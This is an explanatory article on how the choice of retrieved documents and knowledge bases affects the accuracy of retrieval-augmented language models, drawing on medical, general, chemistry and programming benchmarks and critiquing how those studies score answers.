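# How the Choice of Retrieved Documents Affects the Accuracy of Retrieval-Augmented Language Models

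## What retrieval-augmented generation does and how its accuracy is measured

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is a way of answering questions with a language model, a program that has learned to write text from a large body of existing text. Before the model answers, a search program retrieves passages from a set of documents, called the knowledge base, and adds them to the prompt, the text the model reads before it writes. The knowledge base may be a company's internal files, medical textbooks or all of Wikipedia.

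Without retrieval, a model has only its parametric knowledge, meaning what it retained from training. That knowledge has a cutoff date and does not cover private documents. RAG lets people add new documents without retraining the model and lets readers check an answer against the retrieved passages. However, flaws in the documents can affect the answer.

One medical question is whether antiplatelet drugs lower mortality in people with intermittent claudication. Antiplatelet drugs, such as aspirin and clopidogrel, hinder clots by making the blood less sticky. Intermittent claudication is a cramping leg pain on walking, caused by narrowed arteries, and people who have it run a high risk of heart attack and stroke. *Antiplatelet agents for reducing risks in patients with peripheral arterial disease*, a systematic review of 12 studies with 12,168 patients from Cochrane, an organisation that pools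 the results of clinical trials, found that the drugs do lower mortality. The risk ratio for death from any cause is 0.76, meaning that patients on the drugs had 76% of the risk of patients on placebo. The 95% interval is 0.60 to 0.98, with its upper end just below 1, the value for no difference. Yet when Wang and Chen (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for evidence-based clinical question answering*, put the question to GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, without any passages, it answered no.

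### From a collection of documents to an answer

The people who build a RAG system begin by choosing its documents. In medicine, these are usually clinical guidelines, research publications or a hospital's own protocols, according to *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (Kim, Sohn and colleagues, 2025). For *When Retrieval Doesn't Help*, Nourbakhsh, Slavin and colleagues (2026) built four knowledge bases for one set of medical questions: 16.2 million abstracts from PubMed, the American index of biomedical literature; 125,847 excerpts from medical textbooks; about 1.2 million exchanges from the public forum Yahoo Answers; and 112,165 patients' queries with doctors' replies from the site HealthCareMagic. The choice limits what the system can retrieve, since no search can find a mortality figure that none of the documents contains. Most RAG methods also assume the documents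 are reliable without checking them, as Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) point out in *When Retrieval Succeeds and Fails*, although even PubMed contains fraudulent papers.

A program then splits the documents into passages. The size of the passages, called granularity, determines which statements stay together. If a split separates a risk ratio from the sentence that identifies the patients, the passage with the ratio may no longer show which disease it applies to. Nourbakhsh and colleagues kept each PubMed abstract whole and split textbooks into passages of at most 1,000 characters.

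An index makes the passages searchable for the retriever, the program that ranks them by their estimated fit to the question. One common retriever, BM25, looks at the words that question and passage share. In the form in which *Reason Analogically via Cross-domain Prior Knowledge* (2026) sets it out, the score of a passage *d* for a question *q* is

$$\text{BM25}(q,d)=\sum_{t\in q}\text{IDF}(t)\cdot\frac{f(t,d)\,(k_1+1)}{f(t,d)+k_1\left(1-b+b\,\frac{|d|}{\text{avgdl}}\right)}$$

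The sum runs over the words *t* of the question. The term *f(t,d)* is the number of times a word occurs in the passage, |*d*| is the passage's length, and avgdl is the average passage length in the knowledge base. IDF, the inverse document frequency, is larger for rarer words, so "claudication" counts for far more than "patients". The constant *k₁* limits how much repeating a word raises the score, and *b* reduces the advantage of long passages. With the values that Nourbakhsh and colleagues used, 0.9 and 0.4, a word that occurs once in a passage of average length contributes exactly its IDF. Ten occurrences contribute 1.74 times as much, and the contribution stays below 1.9 times the IDF however often the word occurs. Because IDF and the average length depend on the whole knowledge base, adding documents changes the scores of existing passages. In a library of vascular surgery, "claudication"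 is a common word and does little to distinguish passages.

Vector retrieval, or dense retrieval, compares meanings instead of words. An encoder, itself a neural network, turns the question and every passage into vectors, long lists of numbers, and the retriever ranks passages by the cosine of the angle between the two:

$$\text{sim}(q,d)=\frac{\mathbf{h}_q\cdot\mathbf{h}_d}{\lVert\mathbf{h}_q\rVert\,\lVert\mathbf{h}_d\rVert}$$

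The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Encoders learn to give similar vectors to texts with similar meanings, which helps when a question and a document use different words. For example, the question uses "claudication", while the title of Cochrane's summary for lay readers uses "cramping pain in legs". BM25 doesn't count this as a match, but a good encoder gives the two phrases similar vectors.

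Neither BM25 nor vector retrieval is better in every test. In *BM25 Wins at Scale*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested the model Qwen3.6-27B on 500 questions about the files of a fictional company. They enlarged the knowledge base from 1,144 to 511,959 documents while keeping the documents that held the answers the same. On a score that combines correctness with completeness, the system fell from 74.7 to 50.5 with BM25 and from 58.1 to 29.9 with vector retrieval. They used a small encoder, which may account for part of the gap between the methods, but both methods lost more than 24 points when unneeded documents were added. *Parser, Chunking, and Embedding Interactions in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) compared the methods on four Indian regulatory documents. BM25 found more of the needed evidence in two of them and vector retrieval in the other two. BM25 led by 92% to 71% on one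 document and trailed by 87% to 96% on another, under different settings.

Many systems therefore combine the two. Reciprocal rank fusion scores a passage 1/(60 + *r*) for its rank *r* in each list and adds the scores. A passage that comes third in both lists (0.0317) ranks above one that comes first in one list and tenth in the other (0.0307). Some systems then rerank the best candidates with a slower model and drop those that look irrelevant.

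The *k* highest-ranked passages, called the top-*k*, go into the prompt with the question. Nourbakhsh and colleagues set *k* at 5, and Kim and colleagues set it at 16. A larger *k* makes the prompt more likely to include the useful passage, but also adds more passages that don't help. The model then writes its answer. It isn't required to rely on the passages and may answer from parametric knowledge instead.

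### True, faithful and complete

Factuality means that a statement is true, while faithfulness means that it agrees with the retrieved passages, whether or not it is true. Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues (2025) insist on this distinction in *Faithfulness-Aware Uncertainty Quantification for Fact-Checking the Output of Retrieval-Augmented Generation* because many tests of RAG count a true statement as an error if no retrieved passage supports it.

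Suppose a model is asked whether antiplatelet drugs reduce mortality in people with claudication, and the retriever returns a passage that wrongly reports no effect. If the model answers no, it is faithful to the passage but wrong. If the passage instead covers only indigestion as a side effect, a model that answers yes from parametric knowledge is correct, but the passage does not support its answer. A model can also give a wrong answer when the passage is accurate. For example, the Cochrane review reports a risk ratio of 0.54 for cardiovascular death, which a model could easily give as the risk ratio for death from any cause.

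Fadeeva and colleagues break the probability that a statement is true into two parts:

$$P(\text{true})=P(\text{faithful})\,P(\text{true}\mid\text{faithful})+P(\text{unfaithful})\,P(\text{true}\mid\text{unfaithful})$$

Errors in the documents lower *P*(true | faithful). As a hypothetical example, if 80% of a model's statements follow the passages, and 95% of those and 70% of the rest are true, then 90% of all its statements are true. If the documents get worse and only 75% of the statements that follow them are true, the total drops to 74%, even though the model is as faithful as before.

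Completeness is the share of a correct answer's essential facts, which Kim and colleagues call "must-have" statements, that the response contains. If the question is whether a patient with claudication should take antiplatelet drugs, these statements would presumably include the doubled risk of indigestion that the Cochrane review reports (risk ratio 2.11). A response that mentioned only the lower mortality would be factual but incomplete.

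### Five passages for one question

A retriever might return very different passages for the antiplatelet question, as the five examples below illustrate. These examples are not experimental evidence of how GPT-4o-mini would respond to any of them.

| Passage | What it holds | Property that it tests |
|---|---|---|
| The abstract of the Cochrane review | The risk ratio of 0.76 for death from any cause | Whether the passage contains the answer |
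| A paragraph on the same drugs and another outcome | The raised risk of indigestion | Relevance, when the subject is right and the answer is missing |
| A paragraph on an unrelated subject | The care of dental fillings | Relevance, when nothing fits |
| A textbook page from before the main trials | A statement that the effect on mortality is unknown | Whether the information is current |
| A doctored copy of the Cochrane abstract | A risk ratio of 1.24 in place of 0.76 | Factual error |

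An oracle passage is one that researchers pick because it contains the answer. The Cochrane abstract would be an oracle passage, and it is also sufficient context for this question because the model could answer from it alone. The paragraph on indigestion is a distractor, meaning that it is on the subject but does not contain the answer. Retrievers return distractors far more readily than unrelated text, such as paragraphs about dental fillings, because distractors share the question's vocabulary. *Cilostazol for intermittent claudication* (2021), another Cochrane review, is a real near miss. It concerns a drug that doctors prescribe to lengthen the distance patients can walk. Its objectives include mortality, but only for that drug, and a careless reader might apply the result to the whole drug class.

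The doctored abstract shows a limit of retrieval itself. It differs from the genuine one only in a number that does not appear in the question, so BM25 gives both the same score. A retriever estimates how well a document matches the question, which does not indicate whether the document is true. The textbook page is harder to call false, since it may have been right when it was written, and only its date shows that it is outdated. The Cochrane review is also dated, with its last search for trials in April 2011.

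### How studies score the answers

In a multiple-choice test, accuracy is the share of questions on which the model picks the right option. Scoring is easy and requires no judgment. But guessing among four options yields 25% on average, and the test doesn't show what the model would have left out or got wrong in a full answer. Small differences in accuracy are also hard to distinguish from chance. With 500 questions and an accuracy near 60%, the 95% confidence interval extends about four percentage points to either side.

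Expert ratings come closer to what a patient or doctor would want to know. Kim and colleagues had 18 medical experts assess 800 responses to 200 questions. The responses came from two 2024 models, GPT-4o and the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B, each with and without retrieval. GPT-4o split the responses into 15,970 single statements, and the experts marked each as true or false. The results differ depending on whether statements or whole responses are counted. A response counts as factual only if every statement in it is true, and the average response had about twenty. If each statement had a 98% chance of being true, independently of the others, only about two in three responses would be free of error.

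Experts also disagree. Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement between raters, with 1 meaning they always agree and 0 meaning they agree no more often than by chance. It was 0.742 for completeness and only 0.512 for factuality. Kim and colleagues argue that comparisons between models remain reliable because the same expert rated all four responses to a question. This controls for some experts being stricter than others, but not for experts making mistakes.

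Many studies score free-text answers with ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap with a reference answer. It finds the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, allowing gaps. It divides the length of that sequence by the number of words in the answer and, separately, by the number in the reference, then takes the harmonic mean of the two fractions. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) gives two examples that show why this is a weak test of truth. When asked how many episodes a television season had, a model answered "23 episodes", but the reference was "24 episodes". One of the two words matches, so the false answer scores 0.5. When asked for the date of *Pride and Prejudice*, a model gave a correct twelve-word sentence ending in "1813". The reference was only the year, so the true answer scores 0.15. The customary threshold of 0.3 therefore misclassifies both answers.

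The effect on overall test results can be large. In the same work, Mistral-7B's accuracy on one set of trivia questions was 29.0% when measured by ROUGE-L and 64.8% when a second language model judged whether each answer meant the same as the reference. Agreement with human annotators was 0.723 for the judge and 0.142 for ROUGE-L. These agreement figures exaggerate the usual difference because they come from 200 answers chosen because the two methods conflicted. Still, a one-point rise in ROUGE-L is weak evidence that answers have become more accurate.

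Reported gains also need careful reading, because a gain in percentage points can differ greatly from the relative gain. When Kim and colleagues filtered out irrelevant passages and rewrote the search queries, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy rose from 52.8% without retrieval to 64.8% on the medical examination questions of MedMCQA, and from 13.6% to 21.8% on the harder MedXpertQA. They describe these gains as 12% and 8.2%, meaning percentage points. The relative gains are 23% and 60%, so MedXpertQA had the smaller gain in points but a much larger relative gain. Both measures give only the net change, not how many answers retrieval corrected and how many it made wrong.

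### What a fair comparison of documents requires

To learn how a property of documents affects accuracy, an experimenter has to change that property while holding the model, prompt, retriever and questions fixed. Comparing scores from separate studies cannot replace such an experiment. Llama-3.1-8B, answering MedMCQA questions without retrieval, scored 52.8% in a study by Kim and colleagues and 80.8% in one by Nourbakhsh and colleagues. Something in the set-up caused this 28-point difference, which is more than twice the largest gain that Kim and colleagues got from retrieval.

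Nourbakhsh and colleagues come close to the ideal within their own study. They ran five models on every combination of retriever, knowledge base and question set, with one prompt template and always five passages. But passage length differs across the four knowledge bases, so changing the source also changes the length. One of the retrievers, MedCPT, was also trained on PubMed search logs, so comparisons that use it throughout may still favour PubMed. They addressed this second problem by repeating the comparison with other retrievers.

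A comparison also needs a no-retrieval baseline, the accuracy of the same model on the same questions without any passages. On three multiple-choice tests, Llama-3.1-8B averaged 80.9% with PubMed and 77.3% with HealthCareMagic, but 82.8% without retrieval, so both knowledge bases lowered its accuracy. A baseline is also needed when testing a single question. GPT-4o-mini answered no to the antiplatelet question without passages, so a no after reading the doctored abstract could not show whether the abstract had any influence.

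Lastly, a fair comparison of sources needs questions that were not drawn from any of them. Experts wrote the BioASQ questions from PubMed literature. Llama-3.1-8B's ROUGE-L score on these questions rose from 21.65 to 27.43 with PubMed as the knowledge base, but only to 22.07 with textbooks. On the other six sets of open questions, retrieval typically changed the five models' scores by less than a point. PubMed has two advantages on BioASQ, because it contains the material the questions were written from and because ROUGE-L gives higher scores to answers that share that material's wording. Wang and Chen took their antiplatelet question from a Cochrane abstract and excluded the original article from the PubMed results they showed the models.

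## Which knowledge base the passages come from

A medical RAG system can retrieve passages from research abstracts, textbooks, Wikipedia or all of these at once. In experiments that changed only the knowledge base, a specialist collection worked better than a general one for some kinds of medical question but not for others. For some models, every source tested made the answers worse.

### Four medical sources and five question sets

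Xiong, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine*, ran a comparison that later medical studies build on and dispute. Their benchmark, MIRAGE, has 7,663 multiple-choice questions in five sets. Three sets come from examinations: MMLU-Med (six biomedical subjects of a broad academic test), MedQA-US (the US medical licensing examination) and MedMCQA (Indian entrance examinations). The other two ask about research findings. PubMedQA has yes/no/maybe questions, each drawn from a PubMed abstract that Xiong and colleagues withheld from the prompt. The BioASQ set has 618 yes-or-no questions.

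The accompanying software, MedRAG, can search 23.9 million PubMed abstracts, about 9,300 articles from the clinical reference work StatPearls, 18 medical textbooks, Wikipedia, or MedCorp, which combines all four. It retrieved 32 passages for each question. It searched with the question but not the answer options, because people with real medical questions have no such options. The table gives the percentage of questions that GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2023, answered correctly when MedRAG combined the results of four retrievers.

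| Knowledge base | MMLU-Med | MedQA-US | MedMCQA | PubMedQA | BioASQ | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.9 | 65.0 | 55.3 | 36.0 | 74.3 | 60.7 |
| PubMed | 73.4 | 64.7 | 54.8 | 67.2 | 88.5 | 69.7 |
| StatPearls | 73.8 | 65.1 | 53.8 | 30.6 | 59.7 | 56.6 |
| Textbooks | 75.8 | 66.1 | 55.6 | 30.4 | 60.7 | 57.7 |
| Wikipedia | 73.2 | 65.0 | 54.5 | 31.0 | 72.0 | 59.1 |
| MedCorp (all four) | 75.5 | 66.6 | 58.0 | 67.4 | 90.3 | 71.6 |

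PubMed raises average accuracy by nine points, and every other single source lowers it. But the whole gain comes from the two sets whose questions come from the biomedical literature. On PubMedQA, the search ranked the abstract each question was based on first 79.6% of the time, so the model usually had the source text when it answered. On the three examination sets, GPT-3.5 averages 64.4% without passages, 64.3% with PubMed and 64.2% with Wikipedia. It averages 65.8% with textbooks, but with this many questions that lead could be due to chance.

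Retrieval can also lower accuracy sharply. With StatPearls or textbooks, accuracy on the yes-or-no questions of BioASQ falls from 74% to about 60%, where guessing would give 50%. On PubMedQA it falls to about 30%, below the 33% expected from guessing among three options. Presumably the 32 retrieved passages didn't contain the answer and misled GPT-3.5 on questions it could answer without them.

PubMed, which Xiong and colleagues call the only source that improves results on all five sets, does so only if one picks the best of six retriever settings for each set. On MedMCQA, the best setting with PubMed raises accuracy from 55.25% to 55.49%, with a standard error of 0.77 points. The examination results also depend on the model. GPT-4, the stronger OpenAI model of 2023, lost one to three points on each examination set when given passages from MedCorp, but gained 31 points on PubMedQA and eight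 on BioASQ.

They recommended using PubMed or, if resources permit, all four knowledge bases together. In the combined search, a larger share of the passages for examination questions came from textbooks and StatPearls, while more of those for research questions came from PubMed. This reduced the need to choose a source in advance.

### Wikipedia and the open web on medical questions

Later work added other kinds of source. For *MRAG*, a benchmark with documents from PubMed and Wikipedia, Li and Zhu (2026) compared the medical documents, the open-domain documents, both together and a live web search. The model was again GPT-3.5, but they gave it eight passages, used a different retriever and had it revise its first answer. They tested it on PubMedQA, MedQA and DRKG, in which the model must identify the relation between two entities from a database on new uses for existing drugs.

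| Knowledge base | PubMedQA | MedQA | DRKG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 68.5 | 67.0 | 35.5 |
| Open-domain | 57.4 | 63.6 | 31.9 |
| Both | 68.7 | 67.3 | 35.4 |
| Web search | 60.2 | 66.3 | 33.8 |

The specialist documents give higher accuracy on all three sets, by eleven points on PubMedQA and by three to four on the others. On the licensing examination, though, web search is within a point of the medical collection. Examination questions cover established knowledge, which many websites explain, whereas PubMedQA questions are about the findings of particular studies. Adding the open-domain documents to the medical ones had no detectable effect in the experiment.

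The two studies differ on whether passages from Wikipedia are better than no passages. Without passages, GPT-3.5 scored about 36% on PubMedQA in both. Li and Zhu report that the open-domain documents raised this to 57.4%, while Wikipedia lowered it to 31.0% in the earlier study. The prompt probably doesn't explain this 26-point gap, since scores for the three prompts that Li and Zhu compared on this set differed by less than six points. The studies also used different retrievers and numbers of passages, and either could matter. In both studies, PubMed gave higher accuracy than the general source, and that ranking seems more likely to hold for a new system than the size of any gain.

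### Expert sources against lay ones

The medical sources discussed so far all have some claim to expertise. Nourbakhsh and colleagues compared PubMed abstracts and textbooks with posts from the forum Yahoo Answers and doctors' replies on HealthCareMagic. They tested five open models from 2024: Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen2.5-72B. The number before the "B" is the model's size in billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it. Each model answered ten question sets. Seven ask for a written answer and include consumers' questions from Reddit, WebMD and other sites, and three are the examination sets MedMCQA, MedQA and MMLU. For each knowledge base, they ran four retrievers: BM25, its simpler forerunner TF-IDF, the vector retriever MedCPT, and a fusion of BM25 and MedCPT. They labelled each passage in the prompt with its source, so the model had information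 about whether it came from a textbook or a forum.

They conclude that retrieval adds at most one or two points, that expert and lay sources differ by less than two points in most settings, and that the choice of model matters far more than the choice of documents. Their average scores on the three exam sets, in percent, support only part of this.

| Model | No passages | PubMed | Textbooks | Yahoo Answers | HealthCareMagic |
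|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 75.7 | 68.6 | 72.3 | 71.2 | 69.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.3 | 79.7 | 81.1 | 81.4 | 79.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 82.8 | 80.9 | 80.5 | 79.9 | 77.3 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 86.4 | 86.9 | 83.6 | 86.5 | 82.3 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 85.6 | 84.3 | 84.9 | 84.0 | 84.6 |

Eighteen of the twenty combinations of model and source score lower than the same model without passages, so "small gains" overstates these results. Mistral-7B loses seven points with PubMed. Llama-3.1-70B drops 2.8 points with textbooks and 4.1 with HealthCareMagic, although Nourbakhsh and colleagues describe the two large models as staying within one or two points of their baseline.

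The claim about expert and lay sources has better support. On average, the expert sources (PubMed and textbooks) lead the lay sources (Yahoo Answers and HealthCareMagic) by 2.1 points for Llama-3.1-8B, and by less than a point or not at all for the other four models. Individual sources differ more than these averages do. For Llama-3.1-70B, PubMed leads HealthCareMagic by 4.6 points, which is too large a gap to be chance with nearly 2,900 questions. But Yahoo Answers is only 0.4 points behind PubMed and almost three points ahead of the textbooks.

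Most of that spread comes from one question set. On MedQA, Llama-3.1-70B scored 90.8% with PubMed and 91.7% with Yahoo Answers, but 81.1% with textbooks and 80.5% with HealthCareMagic. On the other two sets, the four sources are within three points of each other. The content of the textbooks probably doesn't explain why the model scored ten points lower with them than with a forum, since students read them for this examination. Changing the retriever while keeping the documents the same produces jumps of a similar size. With Yahoo Answers, the model averages 85.8% over the three sets when TF-IDF selects the passages and 81.3% when MedCPT does. Such jumps could come from a fault in how the model wrote its answers or how the researchers read them, so the 4.6 points are weak evidence that PubMed is the better source.

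The printed averages also probably use only the best retriever's result on each question set, because they match or exceed every individual retriever's score, which a mean over retrievers could not do. When the results are averaged over all four retrievers instead, Llama-3.1-70B scores 84.8% with PubMed and 81.6% with HealthCareMagic, and all twenty combinations fall below the no-retrieval baseline.

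That baseline also has a problem. It includes a score of 80.8% for Llama-3.1-8B on MedMCQA, 28 points above the score in the study by Kim and colleagues. In the experiments of Li and Zhu, the far larger GPT-4o reached only 76.2% on questions from the same set. Nourbakhsh and colleagues give no reason for the high score. Their prompt asked for "clinically detailed responses" of up to 300 tokens (word fragments), and they do not describe how they decided which option each response had chosen. A lenient rule, such as accepting any response that mentions the right option, would raise every score. It would distort a comparison between two sources less than a comparison between passages and no passages, because answers may differ in form depending on whether the prompt includes passages.

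The results for PubMed differ on written answers. On average it is the best source for all five models by ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap. But this lead depends heavily on the 80 BioASQ questions, which favour PubMed. Without BioASQ, a lay source has the highest average for four of the five models. Llama-3.1-70B then scores 12.9 with HealthCareMagic, the same as with no passages, and 12.3 with PubMed, its lowest score. The remaining questions are mostly from consumers, and a doctor's reply on HealthCareMagic reads more like the reference answers than an abstract does, which ROUGE-L rewards.

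### Ten sources for general questions

Questions outside medicine allow a wider choice of source. *RAG in the Wild* (Xu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) divided a collection of 1.4 trillion tokens by origin into ten knowledge bases, from Wikipedia and PubMed to computer code and raw web pages. The paper appeared in the *Findings* of the Association for Computational Linguistics in July 2026. It tested seven models: Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3.1-8B, three sizes of Qwen3 (4B, 8B and 32B), GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o. Each model was given the five best passages from one source or from all ten together.

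Of the six question sets, MMLU and the harder MMLU-Pro cover many academic subjects, ARC-Challenge and SciQ cover natural science, CSBench covers computer science, and SimpleQA contains questions about single facts. Xu and colleagues removed the SimpleQA questions that people had written from Wikipedia pages to keep the comparison fair.

They express each result as a relative gain,

$$\Delta(p_s)=\frac{p_s-\rho}{\rho}$$

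where *p<sub>s</sub>* is the accuracy with passages from source *s* and *ρ* is the accuracy of the same model without passages. A value of 0.24 means 24% more correct answers, and −0.25 means a quarter fewer. Since *ρ* is the divisor, the value explodes when a model knows almost nothing. A rise from 2% to 32% gives a relative gain of 15, while a rise from 40% to 70% gives 0.75, although both amount to 30 percentage points.

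On SimpleQA, this makes one model look very good. The last column of the table gives the share of questions that GPT-4o answered correctly with that source alone, but not with any other source, with all sources together, or without passages.

| Source | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-32B | GPT-4o | Only this source (GPT-4o) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 31.48 | 1.74 | 0.24 | 16.3% |
| Common Crawl (web pages) | 12.60 | 0.16 | −0.16 | 4.4% |
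| C4 (filtered web pages) | 7.92 | −0.21 | −0.20 | 3.1% |
| Books | 3.74 | −0.61 | −0.21 | 1.5% |
| Stack Exchange | 2.73 | −0.76 | −0.28 | 0.9% |
| Mathematics | 2.48 | −0.69 | −0.24 | 1.2% |
| peS2o (research papers) | 1.84 | −0.72 | −0.26 | 1.1% |
| GitHub (code) | 1.36 | −0.77 | −0.27 | 0.9% |
| STEM preprints | 1.05 | −0.82 | −0.25 | 0.9% |
| PubMed | 0.20 | −0.86 | −0.25 | 0.7% |
| All ten | 32.99 | 2.32 | 0.35 | |

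A gain of 32.99 means that Llama-3.1-8B answered 34 times as many questions correctly with passages as without. Since accuracy cannot exceed 100%, its baseline must have been below 3%. The smaller Llama-3.2-3B had a relative gain of 6.44 with Wikipedia and answered at least 22.6% of questions correctly with that source, so its baseline was above 3%. The larger model therefore did worse without passages, perhaps because it often declined to answer or because its wording did not match the reference exactly, as the scoring required. Much of its gain reflects this oddly low baseline rather than the effect of the documents.

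The order of the sources is more informative than the size of the gains. Wikipedia improved accuracy for all seven models, although none of the remaining questions came from it. Each of the other nine sources lowered GPT-4o's accuracy. With PubMed, GPT-4o lost a quarter of its correct answers and Qwen3-32B lost 86%. A retriever set to return five passages will return five even when the source has nothing on the subject. Searching all ten sources together gave every model higher accuracy than searching Wikipedia alone.

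Specialist sources did not reliably give the largest gains on questions in their own field. With Llama-3.1-8B on computer science questions, retrieving from GitHub brought a relative gain of 9% and from STEM preprints 6%, compared with 12% for Wikipedia and 14% for Common Crawl. Encyclopedias and websites provide the kind of explanation needed to answer such questions more than code and research papers do.

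Outside SimpleQA, every source had less effect on larger models. With all ten sources, the relative gain on MMLU was 15% for Llama-3.2-3B, 4% for Qwen3-4B, 1% for Qwen3-32B and −1% for GPT-4o, probably because the larger models had already learned most of what the passages contained. The choice of source made almost no difference to GPT-4o on MMLU's general academic questions, where the relative change ranged only from −2% to −1% across the single sources.

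Better ranking did not change this picture. Xu and colleagues had a second, slower model choose the best five of 30 candidate passages, and GPT-4o's gain on SimpleQA with all sources rose only from 0.35 to 0.39. (Their results with this step for ARC-Challenge repeat those for SciQ digit for digit, evidently by mistake, so the test covers five question sets.)

### Letting a model choose the source

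Llama-3.1-8B answers some questions correctly only when the passages come from one particular source. Across all sources, these questions make up about 8% of ARC-Challenge and nearly 40% of SimpleQA. These shares seem to support Xu and colleagues' conclusion that a system should send each question to the source that suits it.

The argument is sound for SimpleQA, where a lucky guess at a name or date is rare. Llama-3.1-8B answered 23.8% of all the questions correctly only with Wikipedia, the source one would expect to help. The argument is much weaker for multiple-choice tests. On MMLU, the same model solved 1.3% of the questions only with Wikipedia, 1.9% only with GitHub and 2.2% only with books, yet code repositories are unlikely to hold more of the answers to questions on law and history than an encyclopedia does. Guessing could explain some of this pattern. A model that guessed independently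 among four options with each of ten sources would be right with exactly one source on 19% of the questions.

Xu and colleagues also tested whether a language model can choose the source. They gave the three Qwen3 models a question from MMLU or MMLU-Pro and a one-sentence description of each source, and asked for the name of the best source, or "no" if the question needed no retrieval. They used one prompt that required an immediate choice and another that let the model reason first. Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-32B or GPT-4o then answered the question with passages from the chosen source.

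Neither version consistently beat a plain search of all ten sources. Both often did worse than that search, and sometimes worse than no retrieval. Letting the model reason first helped only slightly, and the 32B model chose sources no better than the 4B model. Xu and colleagues think this is probably because the sources overlap, so their descriptions don't show which one holds the answer, and because models aren't trained to compare sources.

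The test also made it hard for choosing a source to show a benefit. The choosing model saw only ten descriptions, while a search of all sources compares actual passages with the question. On MMLU, the sources also differ so little for a strong model that even a perfect choice would gain little beyond luck. SimpleQA would have been a better test, because GPT-4o loses a quarter of its correct answers there when given the wrong source. Even on SimpleQA, though, always using Wikipedia would be hard to beat by choosing one source per question. The experiment shows that these three models, all from 2025, choose poorly from short descriptions. It did not test whether a model that had seen sample passages from each source would do better.

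### Chemistry and programming

The choice of source matters a great deal in chemistry. *Benchmarking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Chemistry* (Zhong, Jin and colleagues, 2025) compares six sources on 1,932 questions from four datasets. MMLU-Chem has 303 examination questions, and SciBench has 229 calculations from college textbooks. ChemBench4K has 800 multiple-choice questions on tasks such as predicting the product of a reaction. Mol-Instructions has 600 open tasks, such as designing a molecule to fit a description. The table gives the scores of GPT-3.5 when it received five passages found by a combination of retrievers. For Mol-Instructions, the score combines several measures of how closely an answer resembles the reference answer.

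| Source | Passages | MMLU-Chem | SciBench | ChemBench4K | Mol-Instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 49.2 | 9.7 | 30.5 | 29.0 |
| PubChem (database of molecules) | 14.6 million | 48.8 | 9.1 | 37.4 | 29.6 |
| PubMed | 23.9 million | 48.2 | 9.0 | 37.1 | 25.7 |
| Chemical patents | 143,000 | 49.2 | 10.7 | 43.4 | 56.7 |
| Semantic Scholar (research papers) | 32.7 million | 44.6 | 8.9 | 39.1 | 31.8 |
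| OpenStax (textbooks) | 5,521 | 52.5 | 11.6 | 37.3 | 29.4 |
| Wikipedia | 29.9 million | 50.2 | 10.7 | 38.0 | 27.7 |
| All six | | 52.8 | 8.8 | 44.5 | 45.8 |

Retrieving from patents almost doubles the score on Mol-Instructions, while no other single source adds three points or more. Patents describe how to make compounds, and many of the tasks involve predicting the product or the ingredients of a reaction, so a retrieved passage may well contain that reaction or a very similar one. As with PubMed and PubMedQA, such a large gain suggests that the questions and the documents share an origin, or at least a subject.

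Larger sources are not reliably more useful here. The textbooks, with only 5,521 passages, score highest of any single source on both sets of textbook-style questions, while the research papers, with 32.7 million passages, score lowest. Both question sets are small, however, and a three-point lead on 303 questions could be due to chance.

Every source, including Wikipedia and PubMed, raises the score on ChemBench4K by at least six points. This shared gain may have little to do with what the documents contain. Passages in the prompt could, for example, change the form of GPT-3.5's answers or how often it picks a particular option. Only the further six points that patents add over PubChem are evidence that patents in particular help.

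*CodeRAG-Bench* (Wang, Asai and colleagues, 2024) tests retrieval for programming tasks, using solved programming problems, online tutorials, code library manuals, posts from the forum Stack Overflow and files from GitHub. Stack Overflow posts and tutorials considerably improved the programs that StarCoder and GPT-4o wrote, but the gains were small on tasks inside a large existing project.

They also gave the models oracle passages, the documents a perfect search would return, to measure how much these could help. The benefit depended on whether the model already knew the material. For data-science problems, the documents were manuals of common Python libraries, and GPT-4o's success rate fell from 52.7% to 51.2%. For SWE-bench-Lite, where the model has to repair an error in a real project, the documents were the files that needed changing. Success rose from 2.3% to 30.7%, since it is hard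 for a model to repair a file it has not seen. For the simple exercises of HumanEval, the document contained the solution, and success rose from 75.6% to 92.6%.

Having the right source in the knowledge base did not ensure that the retriever ranked the needed documents highly. BM25 scored 100 on HumanEval but 5.2 on the data-science manuals, on a scale from 0 to 100 for how high the needed documents rank. The best of the ten retrievers reached 33.1 on the manuals. Retrieval this poor could make useful documents look worthless in a comparison of sources.

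### What "the best source" can mean

In these experiments a source has a separate accuracy for each kind of question, and its overall accuracy depends on how often each kind comes up:

$$A(s)=\sum_t w_t\,a(s,t)$$

Here *a(s,t)* is the accuracy with source *s* on questions of type *t*, and *w<sub>t</sub>* is the share of questions that are of that type. Anyone who calls one source the best has assumed a set of shares, often without saying so.

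For GPT-3.5 on medical questions, the better knowledge base depends heavily on the mix of examination and research questions. Accuracy on the examination sets is 65.8% with textbooks and 64.3% with PubMed. On the two research sets, it is 45.5% with textbooks and 77.9% with PubMed. Textbooks therefore give higher overall accuracy only if research questions make up less than about 4.5% of the total. The MIRAGE average gives research questions 40% of the weight, although they are 15% of the benchmark's questions. A tutor for medical students and a search tool for researchers could therefore need different knowledge bases, even with the same model and retriever.

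One could instead pick the best source for each type of question. Using the best single source for each of the five medical sets would have averaged 70.6%, compared with 69.7% for PubMed throughout. The pool of all four sources, which requires no such choice, scored 71.6%. In chemistry, however, the pool of all six sources scored only 38.0, below both the 40.0 for patents throughout and the 41.0 that the best single source for each set would give.

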